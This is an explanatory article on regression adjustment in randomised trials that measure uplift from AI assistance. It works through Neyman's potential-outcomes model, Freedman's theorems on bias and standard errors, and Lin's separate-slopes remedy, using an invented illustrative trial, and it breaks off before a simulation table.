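# Regression Adjustment in Randomised Trials of AI Assistance: Bias, Standard Errors and Freedman's Critique

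## What an uplift trial estimates and what regression adjustment changes

An uplift trial is a randomised trial that measures how much access to an AI model changes people's performance on a task. Researchers usually assign participants at random to one of two groups, called arms. People in one arm work with the internet only, and people in the other work with the internet and an AI model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) used this design with 153 novices in a laboratory. Everyone attempts the same task, and the difference between the two arms' average scores estimates the effect of access.

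Analysts often use a regression to adjust the comparison between groups for something known about each participant before assignment, such as a baseline test score or years of experience. This is called regression adjustment, and the characteristic is called a covariate. The step is routine in many fields, but Freedman (2008), in *On Regression Adjustments in Experiments with Several Treatments*, objected that random assignment does not justify the regression.

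The objection matters because decisions depend on the size of the estimate. When Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4, it applied stricter protections because it could no longer confidently rule out uplift to people with basic science backgrounds who might try to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company has since changed its threshold for novel weapons from AI that can "significantly help" threat actors to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Both wordings concern how large an effect is, so an estimate that is off by some points, or has too narrow a margin of error, could put a model on the wrong side of the threshold.

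Claims about productivity rest on the same design, but the outcome is often the minutes taken to finish a job rather than a grade. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that uplift can be zero or negative. Many of the trials are small. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners about 16 studies, seven of which concerned worst-case misuse. Sample sizes ranged from under 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110.

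### Potential outcomes and Neyman's model

Take one participant, number i. Before the assignment there are, in principle, two scores for this person: a_i, the score with the AI model, and b_i, the score with the internet only. Statisticians call these the person's potential outcomes. The effect of access on this person is a_i − b_i, which no trial can observe, since each person works in one arm. A trial can, however, estimate the average treatment effect, meaning the mean outcome if everyone in the trial had access minus the mean outcome if no one had:

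average treatment effect = ā − b̄

The bars stand for means over all n participants, including those whose score under the condition in question nobody will ever see.

The idea comes from farming. Splawa-Neyman (1990), in *On the Application of Probability Theory to Agricultural Experiments*, a translation of part of a Polish paper from 1923, imagined one urn for each crop variety, with one ball for each plot of a field. Each ball is marked with the yield that the variety would give on that plot. Drawing a plot's ball from one urn removes that plot's balls from all the other urns, just as sowing a plot with one variety makes it impossible to see what another would have yielded there. In what statisticians now call Neyman's model, the participants and both of their potential scores are fixed, and only the assignment is random.

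The textbook regression model instead treats the arms and covariates as fixed. Randomness enters through an error term in each person's score, and the analyst makes assumptions about that term. Randomly assigning people to arms guarantees the randomness in Neyman's model but nothing about the error terms, and Freedman's critique starts from this mismatch.

In Neyman's model, the average treatment effect describes only the people in the trial, so it may not carry over to other novices or to next year's AI model. It also measures the effect of having access to AI, however people use it. Each person's two potential scores are well defined only if they don't depend on which arm other people are in, and if the conditions in each arm stay the same throughout the trial. Paskov and colleagues interviewed practitioners who described AI models that changed mid-study and control groups that gained access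 to AI tools, and adjusting for baseline skill corrects neither problem.

### The illustrative trial

An invented trial makes the quantities concrete. Nobody ran it, and its numbers are there for easy arithmetic. Scores run from 0 to 100. Each participant has a baseline skill z, which has mean 0 and variance 1 across the participants, so that z = 1 means one standard deviation above the average. The potential outcomes are

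internet only: b_i = 50 + 10z_i + e_i

internet plus AI: a_i = 56 + 2z_i + e_i

The residual e_i is the part of a person's score that baseline skill does not account for. It has mean 0 and standard deviation 12, is uncorrelated with z, and is the same for a given person in every arm. Each unit of skill adds 10 points with the internet only and 2 points with AI. *Agnostic Notes on Regression Adjustments to Experimental Data* (Lin, 2013), the best-known reply to Freedman, has an example that uses the same two numbers the other way round. The levels 50 and 56 set the average treatment effect at 6 points and do not affect any variance.

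Subtracting the internet-only line from the AI line gives each person's effect, 6 − 8z_i. Someone one standard deviation below average gains 14 points from access, an average participant gains 6, and someone one standard deviation above average loses 2. The variance of the scores is 10² + 12² = 244 with the internet only and 2² + 12² = 148 with AI. The variance of the individual effects is 8² = 64.

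### The difference in means and Neyman's variance estimate

The unadjusted estimate is the difference in means, Ȳ_A − Ȳ_B, where Y is the observed score, A the AI arm and B the internet-only arm. Each arm is a random sample of the participants, so its mean is an unbiased estimate of the mean score if all participants had been assigned to that arm. The difference in means is therefore an unbiased estimate of the average effect of assignment to the AI arm rather than the internet-only arm. This holds without assuming a linear model or normally distributed scores.

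Any single trial will still miss. There are roughly 10²⁹ ways to split 100 people into two arms of 50, and each split gives its own difference in means. The variance across all the splits is

S_a²/n_a + S_b²/n_b − S_τ²/n

Here S_a² and S_b² are the variances of the two potential outcomes over all n participants, S_τ² is the variance of the individual effects, and n_a and n_b are the sizes of the arms. The data supply estimates of S_a² and S_b². They supply none of S_τ², because nobody reveals both scores. Neyman met the same obstacle as an unknown correlation between the yields of two varieties on one plot, and advised setting it to 1. The variance estimate that now goes by Neyman's name drops the last term altogether:

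s_a²/n_a + s_b²/n_b

where s_a² and s_b² are the variances of the scores observed in each arm. On average this is too large by S_τ²/n, and it is exactly right only when access changes everyone's score by the same amount.

With 50 people in each arm of the illustrative trial, the true variance is 244/50 + 148/50 − 64/100 = 7.20, a standard error of 2.68 points. Neyman's estimate averages 7.84, a standard error of 2.80. The overstatement is slight here, but it can be large. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) describes a simulation with 60 treated and 40 untreated units that changes how the two sets of potential outcomes are paired but keeps the spread of each set the same. With a constant effect, the true variance was 0.036, the estimate averaged 0.036, and the 95 per cent interval covered the true effect 94.7 per cent of the time. With the pairing reversed, the true variance fell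 to 0.007, but the average estimate did not change, and the interval covered the true effect every time.

Statisticians call an estimate that errs in this direction conservative. The word is somewhat misleading when the effect is a hazard. The textbook gives the example of a drug's side effects, which researchers can underreport when the interval is too wide. Help with building a weapon is a similar case.

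### Why analysts adjust, and what the regression does

Random assignment balances skill across the arms on average over all possible assignments, but in the assignment that actually happens, one arm gets more of the skilled people. With 50 people per arm in the illustrative trial, the gap between the arms' mean skill has a standard deviation of √(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.2, so about one trial in three will have a gap of at least 0.2 in either direction. Skilled people would have scored higher anyway, so the skill gap contributes to the difference in mean scores.

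The textbook reason for adjusting is to remove that noise. *Regression adjustment in randomized experiments*, Lin's guest post for the World Bank, gives the example of an education programme whose outcome is tenth-grade reading scores. The same pupils' ninth-grade scores predict much of the variation, and a regression that includes them "soaks up" that part. The conventional advice is to adjust if the analyst picks the covariates in advance, the treatment cannot affect them, they correlate with the outcome, and there are far fewer of them than participants.

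The commonest version is shared-slope adjustment, also called analysis of covariance or ANCOVA. The analyst fits

Y_i = α + τT_i + βz_i + error_i

by least squares, with T_i equal to 1 in the AI arm and 0 in the internet-only arm. The fitted value of τ is the adjusted estimate of the average treatment effect. There is one β, so the regression gives skill the same slope in both arms.

A few lines of algebra show what this does. Because the regression contains an intercept and an arm indicator, least squares makes the residuals in each arm sum to zero. The fitted values therefore reproduce each arm's average exactly (hats mark fitted values):

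Ȳ_A = α̂ + τ̂ + β̂z̄_A

Ȳ_B = α̂ + β̂z̄_B

Subtracting the second line from the first and rearranging gives

τ̂ = (Ȳ_A − Ȳ_B) − β̂(z̄_A − z̄_B)

The adjusted estimate is the difference in means minus the slope β̂ times the covariate imbalance. This identity holds in every data set, whether or not scores are linear in the covariate. With several covariates, the formula subtracts one such product for each, and with several arms, it applies to each pair with the same β̂. If the arms have the same mean z, adjustment does not change the estimate. The imbalance depends only on which participants were assigned to each arm, so the dispute over adjustment is about β̂, which the regression estimates from the trial's own outcomes and applies to both arms.

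Suppose, in the illustrative trial, that the AI arm draws the slightly more skilled half, with mean skill 0.1 against −0.1, and that the residuals average zero in each arm and are unrelated to skill there. The average scores are then 56.2 and 49.0, a difference of 7.2 points where the truth is 6. With arms of equal size and an equal spread of skill in each, the shared slope comes out midway between 2 and 10, at 6, and the adjusted estimate is

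7.2 − 6 × 0.2 = 6.0

The correction is exact here partly because the arms are equal in size. Across all possible splits into two arms of 50, shared-slope adjustment lowers the true variance from 7.20 to about 5.76, and the standard error from 2.68 to 2.40 points. To get the same precision from the difference in means, the trial would need about 125 people instead of 100. Analysts have good reason to want the adjustment, because it saves the trial from paying another 25 novices for days or weeks of work.

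### Bias, true variance and estimated variance

Three properties of an estimate are easy to run together here, and Freedman's critique concerns all of them.

Bias is the difference between an estimator's average over all possible assignments and the average treatment effect. The extra 1.2 points in the previous example are the error from one assignment, not bias. The mirror-image assignment, with the more skilled half in the internet-only arm, would produce an equal error in the opposite direction. The difference in means is unbiased at any sample size. So is an adjustment with a slope fixed in advance, because the imbalance averages zero over all assignments. But β̂ also varies with the assignment, and when its errors are correlated with the imbalance, the product of the two does not average zero and the adjusted estimate is biased.

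Some of the disagreement about bias is about what to average over. Ding (2019), in *Two seemingly paradoxical results in linear models*, considers a case where access has the same effect on everyone and the regression model is true. If the assignment is held fixed and only the error terms vary, the difference in means is biased by the covariate's slope times its imbalance between arms, while the adjusted estimate is unbiased. An analyst looking at two visibly unequal arms may well find this average more natural. Freedman, following Neyman, averages over assignments and does not assume that the regression model is true.

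The true sampling variance, such as the 7.20 and 5.76 above, measures how much an estimate varies across all possible assignments. Nobody knows it in a real trial, because only one assignment takes place and half of the potential outcomes are never observed.

The standard error in a published table is the square root of a variance estimated from a single data set. For the difference in means, this variance can be estimated with Neyman's formula or with the default formula in least-squares software. The default formula assumes that outcomes vary equally in every arm, which is false in the illustrative trial, where the variances are 244 and 148. A smaller standard error after adjustment may mean that the estimate is more precise, or only that the formula is wrong for the data. Ding notes that the estimated variances can differ from the true ones, especially when the regression model is wrong.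 Freedman showed that, under Neyman's model, the adjusted estimate is generally biased in finite samples, that its true variance can exceed that of the difference in means, and that the conventional formula can give the wrong variance however large the trial is.

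## What Freedman proved about adjusted estimates

Freedman set out the critique in two papers in 2008. *On regression adjustments to experimental data*, in *Advances in Applied Mathematics*, covers two-arm trials. The paper on several treatments, in the *Annals of Applied Statistics*, extends the results to three arms with a single covariate. The two papers' formulas for two arms look different but are equivalent, so the three-arm theorems are enough to follow the argument. Freedman expected these theorems to extend to any fixed number of arms and covariates, though he had not checked the details.

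### Why random assignment does not justify the regression

With three arms, A, B and C, participant i has three potential outcomes, a_i, b_i and c_i. Let U_i, V_i and W_i be indicators for the three arms, so that U_i is 1 if the participant is in arm A and 0 otherwise, and so on. The observed score is then

Y_i = a_i·U_i + b_i·V_i + c_i·W_i

This equation is true by definition. The regression model is

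Y_i = β_1·U_i + β_2·V_i + β_3·W_i + β_4·z_i + error_i

The equations look alike, but a_i varies from person to person, while β_1 is the same for everyone. The usual proof that least squares is unbiased assumes that the coefficients are the same for everyone, and Freedman attributes the bias to their variation. The usual standard error also relies on the errors being independent draws with the same spread for everyone, unrelated to arm or covariate. Neyman's model contains no such draws.

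In the illustrative trial, with two arms of 50 and a shared slope of about 6, the fitted line leaves an error term of −4z_i + e_i for a person in the AI arm and 4z_i + e_i for a person in the internet-only arm. This error falls by 4 points per unit of skill in the AI arm and rises by 4 in the internet-only arm, although the model assumes it is noise unrelated to skill.

An analyst can still run the regression, and the theorems describe how its estimate varies over all possible assignments. Most of the theorems concern the limit of a sequence of ever larger trials, in which each arm keeps a roughly constant share of the participants and a few extreme scores never dominate.

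### Random error and bias

Freedman scales the covariate to have mean 0 and variance 1, like skill in the illustrative trial. Write q_a for the slope of a on z over all n participants, and q_b and q_c for the other two slopes. Least squares estimates the mean score under condition A by

Ȳ_A − Q̂·z̄_A

Here Q̂ is the fitted shared slope, earlier written β̂, and the formulas for B and C use the same one. As the trial grows, Q̂ settles on

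Q = p_A·q_a + p_B·q_b + p_C·q_c

where p_A, p_B and p_C are the arms' shares of the participants. The shared slope is therefore an average of the three true slopes, and each arm counts in proportion to its size.

As with any slope fixed in advance, using Q itself would leave the estimates unbiased. Theorem 2 gives the cost of having to estimate it:

adjusted estimate − true mean = ζ/√n − K/n + ρ

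The term ζ/√n is the random error that would remain if the analyst knew Q. It averages zero and is approximately normal in large trials. The term −K/n is the leading part of the bias, and ρ is a remainder of order 1/n^(3/2). Going from 100 participants to 400 halves the random error but cuts the leading part of the bias to a quarter, so the bias shrinks relative to the standard error as the trial grows.

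For arm A, the constant is

K_A = k_a − (p_A·k_a + p_B·k_b + p_C·k_c)

Here k_a is the average of (a_i − ā)·z_i² over all participants, and k_b and k_c are defined the same way for the other conditions. k_a is large when people at the extremes of the covariate score differently from people in the middle. People at the extremes strongly affect the fitted slope, and they also shift the average covariate of the arm they are assigned to. Freedman attributes the bias to the covariance between the slope and these averages.

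The formula above corrects a minor error that Lin found in the printed equations (17) and (18). They omit centring the potential outcomes, that is, subtracting ā from each a_i, b̄ from each b_i and so on. Without centring, adding 50 points to every score in one condition would change K, but the true bias would stay the same because least squares would raise that arm's estimate by exactly 50. In the illustrative trial with 100 people and a symmetric spread of skill, the uncentred version gives a leading bias of −0.06 points in the estimated effect, and the centred version gives zero. The error does not affect the theorem, because Freedman's proof sets all three means to zero before it derives the bias.

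The leading bias term in a treatment comparison is the difference between the two arms' formulas. For A relative to B, this is −(k_a − k_b)/n, which depends on how the individual effects a_i − b_i vary with z_i². It is zero when access changes everyone's score by the same amount.

The bias shrinks like this only if each arm has its own indicator in the regression. Suppose a trial gives people no model, a weak model or a strong one, and the analyst codes these as 0, 1 and 2 and fits a straight line. Freedman warns that the estimate is likely to be inconsistent, meaning that it approaches a wrong value as more people take part.

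### The limit of the conventional variance

Theorem 3 concerns the conventional variance, which software works out by pooling the residuals from every arm. For the effect of C relative to A, it tends to

(σ²/n)·(1/p_A + 1/p_C), where σ² = p_A·S_a² + p_B·S_b² + p_C·S_c² − Q²

By Theorem 2, the true variance tends to

(1/n)·[(1/p_A − 1)·var(a − Qz) + (1/p_C − 1)·var(c − Qz) + 2·cov(a − Qz, c − Qz)]

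The two expressions generally differ. Both shrink in proportion to 1/n, so their ratio stays the same, and recruiting more people does not make the conventional standard error more accurate in relative terms.

In Freedman's Example 2, arms A and C each have a quarter of the participants and arm B has half. The three potential outcomes and the covariate all have variance 1 and are uncorrelated with one another. The true variance of the estimated effect of C relative to A is

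(3 × 1 + 3 × 1 + 2 × 0)/n = 6/n

and the conventional variance is

(4 + 4) × (0.25 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 1)/n = 8/n

The conventional standard error is about 15 per cent too large. If the variance of b is 1/4 instead of 1, the true variance is still 6/n, because arms A and C are unchanged, but the conventional variance falls to 8 × (0.25 + 0.125 + 0.25)/n = 5/n. The standard error is then about 9 per cent too small, and a nominal 95 per cent interval covers the true effect only about 93 per cent of the time, even in a huge trial.

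The covariate in this example is uncorrelated with every potential outcome, so Q = 0, and adjusting for it changes nothing in a large trial. An analyst who regressed the scores on the arm indicators alone would get the same 8/n and 5/n from the default formula. The error comes from pooling the variances. Half the participants the software uses to estimate the error variance are in arm B, which is not part of the comparison.

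Lin objects that Freedman treated the choice of estimate and the choice of variance formula as one decision. Freedman paired the difference in means with a formula that allows the variance to differ between arms, and regression with a formula that assumes it is equal, but an analyst can use either type of formula with either estimate. Robust standard errors do not assume equal variances, so they deal with the problem in large samples. Theorem 3 is therefore a good reason to distrust the default standard errors from regression software, but not a reason to leave out the covariate.

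### When adjustment loses precision

The objection to precision is harder to answer, because it concerns the true variance and no change of formula for the standard error can help. On whether adjustment improves precision, Freedman writes: "The answer is sometimes." Theorem 4 gives the reduction in variance for the comparison of C with A, in large trials, as

Γ/(n·p_A·p_C), where Γ = 2Q·(p_C·q_a + p_A·q_c) − Q²·(p_A + p_C)

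If Γ is negative, adjustment makes the estimate less precise.

The formula is easier to read after some rearranging. Let

q* = (p_C·q_a + p_A·q_c)/(p_A + p_C)

This is the slope that would minimise the variance of the comparison if the analyst had to apply one slope to both arms. Then

Γ = (p_A + p_C)·Q·(2q* − Q)

Adjustment therefore helps when the shared slope Q lies between zero and twice the best slope. A slope somewhat too large or too small still removes some of the noise from covariate imbalance. The correction adds more noise than it removes when Q has the wrong sign or lies beyond twice the best slope.

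Q can differ from q* for two reasons. The pooled regression estimates the slope from people in every arm, including arms that are not being compared. It also gives a small arm's slope less weight, because the arm contains fewer people, whereas q* gives that slope more weight. A small arm's slope matters most for the correction because its average covariate tends to be furthest from the average for the whole trial.

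Neither problem arises when effects are constant (Example 3). All the slopes are then equal, Q = q*, and Γ is positive unless the covariate is uncorrelated with the outcome. Freedman concludes that adjustment is likely to help if effects are nearly constant.

In Example 4, adjustment can reduce precision in a design with three equal arms. The three potential outcomes are uncorrelated, and the covariate is their sum, z = a + b + c, with variance 1. Each arm's slope equals the variance of its outcome, so the shared slope Q is 1/3. For the comparison of C with A, adjustment reduces precision whenever the variance of b exceeds 2/3. If the variances are 0.1 for a, 0.8 for b and 0.1 for c, the best slope for the comparison is 0.1, but arm B raises the shared slope to more than three times that value. Adjustment then increases the true variance from 0.40/n to 0.67/n and the standard error by 29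 per cent.

A comparable loss can occur in an uplift trial. Suppose the illustrative trial had a third arm of 50 participants, who use a second AI model that shifts everyone's score by the same number of points relative to the first. Skill has a slope of 2 in both AI arms and 10 in the internet-only arm, so the shared slope is 14/3, or about 4.7. The best slope for comparing the two AI models is 2. Since 4.7 is more than twice 2, adjustment makes that comparison slightly less precise, raising the variance from 5.92 to about 6.04. The best slope for comparing the first AI model with the internet alone is 6, so the same regression makes that comparison more precise, cutting the variance from 7.41 to about 6.04.

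Losses of precision appear to be uncommon in real trials. *How should covariates be handled in randomized trials?* (2026) compared methods of adjustment on 50 trials. For continuous outcomes with all covariates in the model, shared-slope adjustment gave the largest gains in precision and rarely produced losses. Across all methods and sample sizes, the median reduction in variance for continuous outcomes was 13.3 per cent, somewhat less than the 20 per cent gain in the illustrative two-arm trial. These results are consistent with Theorem 4, which shows that losses are possible but not how often they occur.

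### When the estimate is exactly unbiased

Theorem 2 concerns bias in large trials. Two further theorems give conditions under which the bias is exactly zero at any sample size.

Theorem 5 requires arms of equal size and constant effects, and its proof uses symmetry. Adjustment changes the three arm averages by −Q̂z̄_A, −Q̂z̄_B and −Q̂z̄_C. With equal arms, the three average covariates sum to zero in every assignment, so the three corrections do too. With constant effects, swapping the arm labels does not change the distribution of the corrections, so all three have the same average over all assignments. Because the corrections sum to zero, that average must be zero.

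Theorem 6 drops both requirements and restricts the covariate instead. The adjusted estimate is unbiased if the average of a is the same in every group of participants who share a value of z, and likewise for b and c. This result is of little practical use. A covariate that meets the condition does not predict the outcome on average, so the analyst has no reason to adjust for it. And if every participant has a different baseline score, each group contains one person, and the condition holds only if everyone has the same potential outcomes.

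Example 5 shows that the adjusted estimate can be biased when the arms are unequal in size, even if the treatment effects are constant. Of the six people in the trial, three have z = 0 and would score 0 under condition A, two have z = −2 and would score 2, and one has z = 4 and would score 4. Condition B adds 1 point to each person's score and condition C adds 2. One person goes to A, one to B and four to C. The trial is small enough to work out the bias by hand.

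A and B have one person each, so the regression fits those two scores exactly and the slope depends only on the four people in C. The table lists the possible pairs of people outside C. Either person in a pair can be the one in A, so the entries for A average over both cases.

| z of the two people outside C | Number of such pairs | Fitted slope | Adjusted mean, A | Adjusted mean, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
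| 0 and 0 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 4.00 |
| 0 and −2 | 6 | 0.47 | 1.47 | 3.26 |
| 0 and 4 | 3 | −1.00 | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| −2 and −2 | 1 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| −2 and 4 | 2 | −1.00 | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| Average over all assignments | | −0.01 | 2.19 | 2.91 |
| True mean | | | 1.33 | 3.33 |

The person with z = 4 causes most of the bias. When this person is outside C, the slope among the remaining four is −1. If the person is in A, the adjusted mean for A is 4 − (−1) × 4 = 8, twice the person's actual score. The covariate average in A and the fitted slope vary together, which causes the bias in Theorem 2.

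The regression's average estimate of the effect of C over A is 0.72 points, while the true effect is 2. Its average estimate for C over B is −0.28, which has the wrong sign, since the true effect is +1.

Freedman's paper instead highlights the comparison of B with A, reporting an average estimate of −1.386 when the true difference is +1. This figure results from a counting error. Freedman averages over 6 × 5/2 = 15 assignments, but 15 is the number of pairs that can be outside C. Each pair can fill A and B in two ways, so there are 30 assignments. Over all 30, the average estimate is 2.19 for A and 3.19 for B, a difference of exactly +1. This follows by symmetry, because A and B are the same size and the effects are constant. The published averages for C and for the slope are correct, since they do not depend on which member of the pair is in A. The example still shows that adjustment can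 be biased when effects are constant and arms are unequal, but the bias is in the comparisons with C.

Constant effects also make the 1/n term of Theorem 2 zero here, as Lin's formula for the leading bias implies. The whole bias in Example 5 therefore comes from the remainder, which shrinks faster than 1/n as the sample grows. The bias is large only because the example has six people, four of whom determine the slope. It should be much smaller in an uplift trial with 100 participants and one baseline test.

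### The exception for two equal arms

Most of these difficulties disappear in the simplest design, with two arms of the same size. With only two arms, the shared slope is Q = p_A·q_a + p_B·q_b, and the best slope is q* = p_B·q_a + p_A·q_b. The slopes are equal when both shares are one half. Adjustment then reduces the variance by 4Q²/n, which cannot be negative. In the illustrative trial, the reduction is 4 × 36/100 = 1.44, the difference between the variances of 7.20 and 5.76 found earlier. This result holds in the limit even if the effects vary or the scores are not linear in skill.

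Lin explains the result with the phrase "two wrongs make a right". In the earlier assignment, the AI arm has an average skill of 0.1 and the internet-only arm −0.1. Ideally, the analyst would subtract 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 points from the AI average and add 10 × 0.1 = 1.0 to the internet-only average. Regression with a shared slope of 6 instead subtracts 0.6 from the first and adds 0.6 to the second. This corrects the AI arm by 0.4 too much and the internet-only arm by 0.4 too little, but the difference between the arms still changes by the correct total of 1.2 points.

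The conventional standard error is also conservative in this design. In the limit, the conventional variance exceeds the true variance by S_τ²/n, where S_τ² is the variance of the individual effects. In the illustrative trial, the conventional variance is 6.40 and the true variance is 5.76, an excess of 0.64. The corresponding standard errors are 2.53 and 2.40 points. Neyman's variance estimate for the unadjusted difference in means is too large by the same amount.

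Even with arms of equal size, the bias term −(k_a − k_b)/n remains when effects vary from person to person. Equal arms also do not guarantee that adjustment improves precision in every small trial, where the regression has to estimate slopes from few people. Lin notes that the precision result holds only in large samples, but takes it to mean that the conventional advice on choosing covariates is sufficient for designs with equal arms.

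Moderately unequal arms are seldom a problem for precision either. Lin uses Freedman's two-arm formula to show that adjusting for a single covariate can reduce precision only if more than three-quarters of the participants are in one arm or the covariate covaries more strongly with the treatment effect than with the expected outcome. Adjustment can still help even when this condition is met. In the illustrative trial with equal arms, skill covaries more strongly with the effect than with the expected outcome, yet adjustment improves precision. It reduces precision only when fewer than a quarter of the participants have the AI model.

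*A Primer on the Analysis of Randomized Experiments* (2024) derives the same exception under a different assumption, that the participants are a random sample from a larger population. In its variance formula, the term that can make adjustment harmful is zero if the arms are the same size or if the covariate has the same slope in both. The primer adds that this reason for preferring the shared slope applies only to trials with two arms.

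In a three-arm trial, adjustment can reduce precision even when the arms are equal in size, as Example 4 shows, and the conventional standard error can also be too small. Suppose that a and c have variance 1 and differ only by a constant, that everyone has the same score under B, and that the covariate is unrelated to the scores. With three equal arms, the true variance of the estimated effect of C over A is 6/n, but the conventional formula gives 4/n. Researchers who compare two AI models with an internet-only arm cannot rely on the two-arm result just because they recruited the same number of people for each.

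### How other researchers received the critique

The abstract of *On regression adjustments to experimental data*, which most readers would have read first, omits the exception. In it, Freedman warns that "almost anything can happen" and that the usual standard errors may overstate or understate precision "by quite large factors". He acknowledges that the bias is small in large samples but does not mention the size of the arms. Lin calls "almost anything can happen" too nihilistic and points out that Freedman's own summaries, and many other people's, leave out the safe case, although Freedman had proved it.

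By 2012 the critique had strongly influenced discussions of method in political science and criminology, and Lin had heard that it came up in referee reports and seminars in development economics. Some readers took it as a general rule against adjustment. In *When Second Best Is Good Enough*, a comparison of a randomised trial with a quasi-experiment in the same setting, Berk, Barnes and colleagues (2010) wrote that "Random assignment does not justify any form of regression with covariates". In the same passage, which Lin quotes, they added that anyone who adjusts regardless is likely to get biased estimates and "badly biased standard errors".

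The first part is defensible if "justify" means making the regression model true. The warning about standard errors is too broad. Freedman's own results show that, in a large trial with two equal arms, if the conventional standard error is wrong, it is too large, and by no more than the alternative he preferred for unadjusted estimates does. Freedman's warning about bias leaves out how quickly the bias shrinks as the trial grows, which matters more to someone deciding whether to adjust than the fact that some bias exists.

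Freedman offered little evidence that adjustment had misled anyone in practice. The several-treatments paper uses only invented worked examples. Freedman does mention some large experiments that researchers had analysed with models. The conclusions depended on the model in a long-term follow-up of people who had cut down on salt, but the results depended on it very little in a trial of hormone replacement therapy.

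Lin credits Freedman with finding the large-sample distribution of the adjusted estimate without assuming a regression model, constant effects or an infinite population, but argues that the problems of precision and standard errors have simple remedies. In *Covariance Adjustments for the Analysis of Randomized Field Experiments*, Berk, Pitkin and colleagues (2013) wrote that Freedman had shown the usual practice "can be badly flawed" and described Lin's remedies as partial. They then reformulated Neyman's model and proposed their own estimator.

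Statisticians still cite Freedman's critique mainly for its warnings. *Unbiased Regression-Adjusted Estimation of Average Treatment Effects in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2025) summarises his two papers as showing that adjustment can introduce bias when the model is wrong, and can be less efficient than the difference in means even in the limit. *Neumann-series corrections for regression adjustment in randomized experiments* (2025) lists lower efficiency when effects vary, inconsistent standard errors and a bias of order 1/n. All of these problems can occur, but a reader planning a trial with two equal arms and a single baseline test would need to go back to the theorems to learn that the first two problems on the second paper's list do not apply in large samples.

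## Choosing between no adjustment, one shared slope and a slope for each arm

Lin accepts that adjustment can make an estimate less precise, but attributes the loss to the shared slope. If the regression gives each arm its own slope, adjustment cannot reduce precision in a large trial, whether or not scores are linear in the covariate. Yang, Tsiatis and others had already proved similar results for participants drawn at random from a larger population, but few people knew of these results, and Freedman apparently did not know of them. Freedman analysed only the shared slope, though he thought the theory would probably extend to separate slopes.

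### The leaf-area analogy

Lin explains the idea with a problem from survey sampling. In a 1937 study, D. J. Watson wanted to know the average surface area of the leaves on a plant. Measuring a leaf's area takes a long time but weighing it is quick, so Watson weighed every leaf and measured the area of only a small sample. If the sampled leaves happen to be lighter than average, their mean area is probably too small, and a regression can correct it:

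estimated mean area = sample's mean area + q × (mean weight of all leaves − mean weight of the sample)

The slope q comes from regressing area on weight in the sample. If the sampled leaves are 0.1 grams too light on average, and area rises by 40 square centimetres per gram, the correction adds 4 square centimetres.

In an uplift trial, each arm is likewise a random sample of the participants, and researchers know everyone's baseline skill. By analogy, they could correct each arm's mean with a slope estimated in that arm, then subtract one corrected mean from the other.

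Sampling theory also explains why the correction is safe in a large sample. If the researcher fixes q in advance, the variance of the corrected mean is proportional to the variance of (area − q × weight) across all the leaves. The least-squares slope is the q that minimises this variance, so the uncorrected mean, which has q = 0, can do no better. In practice the researcher has to estimate the slope, which adds an error equal to the slope's error times the sample's imbalance in weight. Both of these shrink like 1/√n, so their product shrinks like 1/n and soon becomes negligible beside the standard error. The argument holds even if area is not a linear function of weight.

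### The regression with separate slopes

An analyst can fit both slopes in one regression:

Y_i = α + τT_i + βz_i + γT_i(z_i − z̄) + error_i

The slope is β in the internet-only arm and β + γ in the AI arm. The fitted τ is the gap between the two lines at average skill, which works out as

τ̂ = [Ȳ_A − q̂_a(z̄_A − z̄)] − [Ȳ_B − q̂_b(z̄_B − z̄)]

where q̂_a and q̂_b are the slopes fitted in the two arms.

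The regression must subtract the mean z̄ from the covariate in the product term. Otherwise τ̂ is the gap between the lines at z = 0, which may be far from any participant's value. Suppose the illustrative trial had recorded skill as a raw test score with mean 50 and standard deviation 10. A raw score of 0 is five standard deviations below average, where the lines are 6 + 8 × 5 = 46 points apart. An analyst who forgot to centre the scores would report an effect of about 46 points instead of 6.

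The shared slope and separate slopes make the same total correction when the arms are equal in size, as the previous section showed, but not when they are unequal. Suppose the illustrative trial has 200 participants, 40 of them in the AI arm, and the AI arm happens to have a mean skill of 0.2. The internet-only arm then has a mean skill of −0.05. Suppose also that skill has the same spread in both arms and that, within each arm, the residuals average zero and are unrelated to skill. The mean scores are then 56.4 in the AI arm and 49.5 in the internet-only arm, and the difference of 6.9 is 0.9 points too high.

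Separate slopes lower the AI mean by 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 points, to 56.0, and raise the internet-only mean by 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 points, to 50.0, so the estimate is exactly 6. The shared slope is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 10 = 8.4, because four-fifths of the data come from the steeper arm. Adjusting with it subtracts 8.4 × 0.25 = 2.1 points from the unadjusted difference and gives 4.8, which is further from the truth than the unadjusted difference.

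### Lin's theorem and its corollaries

Theorem 1 gives the distribution of the separate-slopes estimate in large trials. It is approximately normal and centred on the average treatment effect, and its variance has the same form as Neyman's:

S_a*²/n_a + S_b*²/n_b − S_τ*²/n

Here a* is the residual from a least-squares regression of the score with AI on z, b* is the residual from a separate regression of the internet-only score on z, and τ* = a* − b*.

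Two corollaries compare this variance with the alternatives. As before, let q* = p_B·q_a + p_A·q_b, the best single slope for the comparison, and let z have variance 1. Then

unadjusted variance − separate-slopes variance = q*²/(n·p_A·p_B)

shared-slope variance − separate-slopes variance = (p_A − p_B)²(q_a − q_b)²/(n·p_A·p_B)

Both expressions are squares divided by positive numbers, so neither can be negative. The first is zero only if q* = 0. With one covariate, this means the slopes are both zero or have opposite signs and cancel. The second is zero if the arms are equal in size or the slopes are the same. It grows with the square of the difference between the slopes, so a moderate difference matters little.

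With several arms, Lin fits a separate regression in each arm and compares the corrected means. In large samples, each comparison is at least as precise as the difference in means, and it is more precise unless the covariates are uncorrelated with both outcomes being compared.

Lin also ran a simulation under conditions chosen to be unfavourable to regression. Each of the 1,000 simulated subjects had a covariate between −4 and 4, and the potential outcomes were sums of exponential curves plus noise. The best-fitting straight lines had slopes of 1.06 under condition A and −0.73 under condition B. Lin reassigned the subjects 40,000 times for each of five splits between the two conditions. The table gives the standard deviations from the large-sample formulas, in thousandths. The simulated standard deviations differed from these by at most 1 thousandth.

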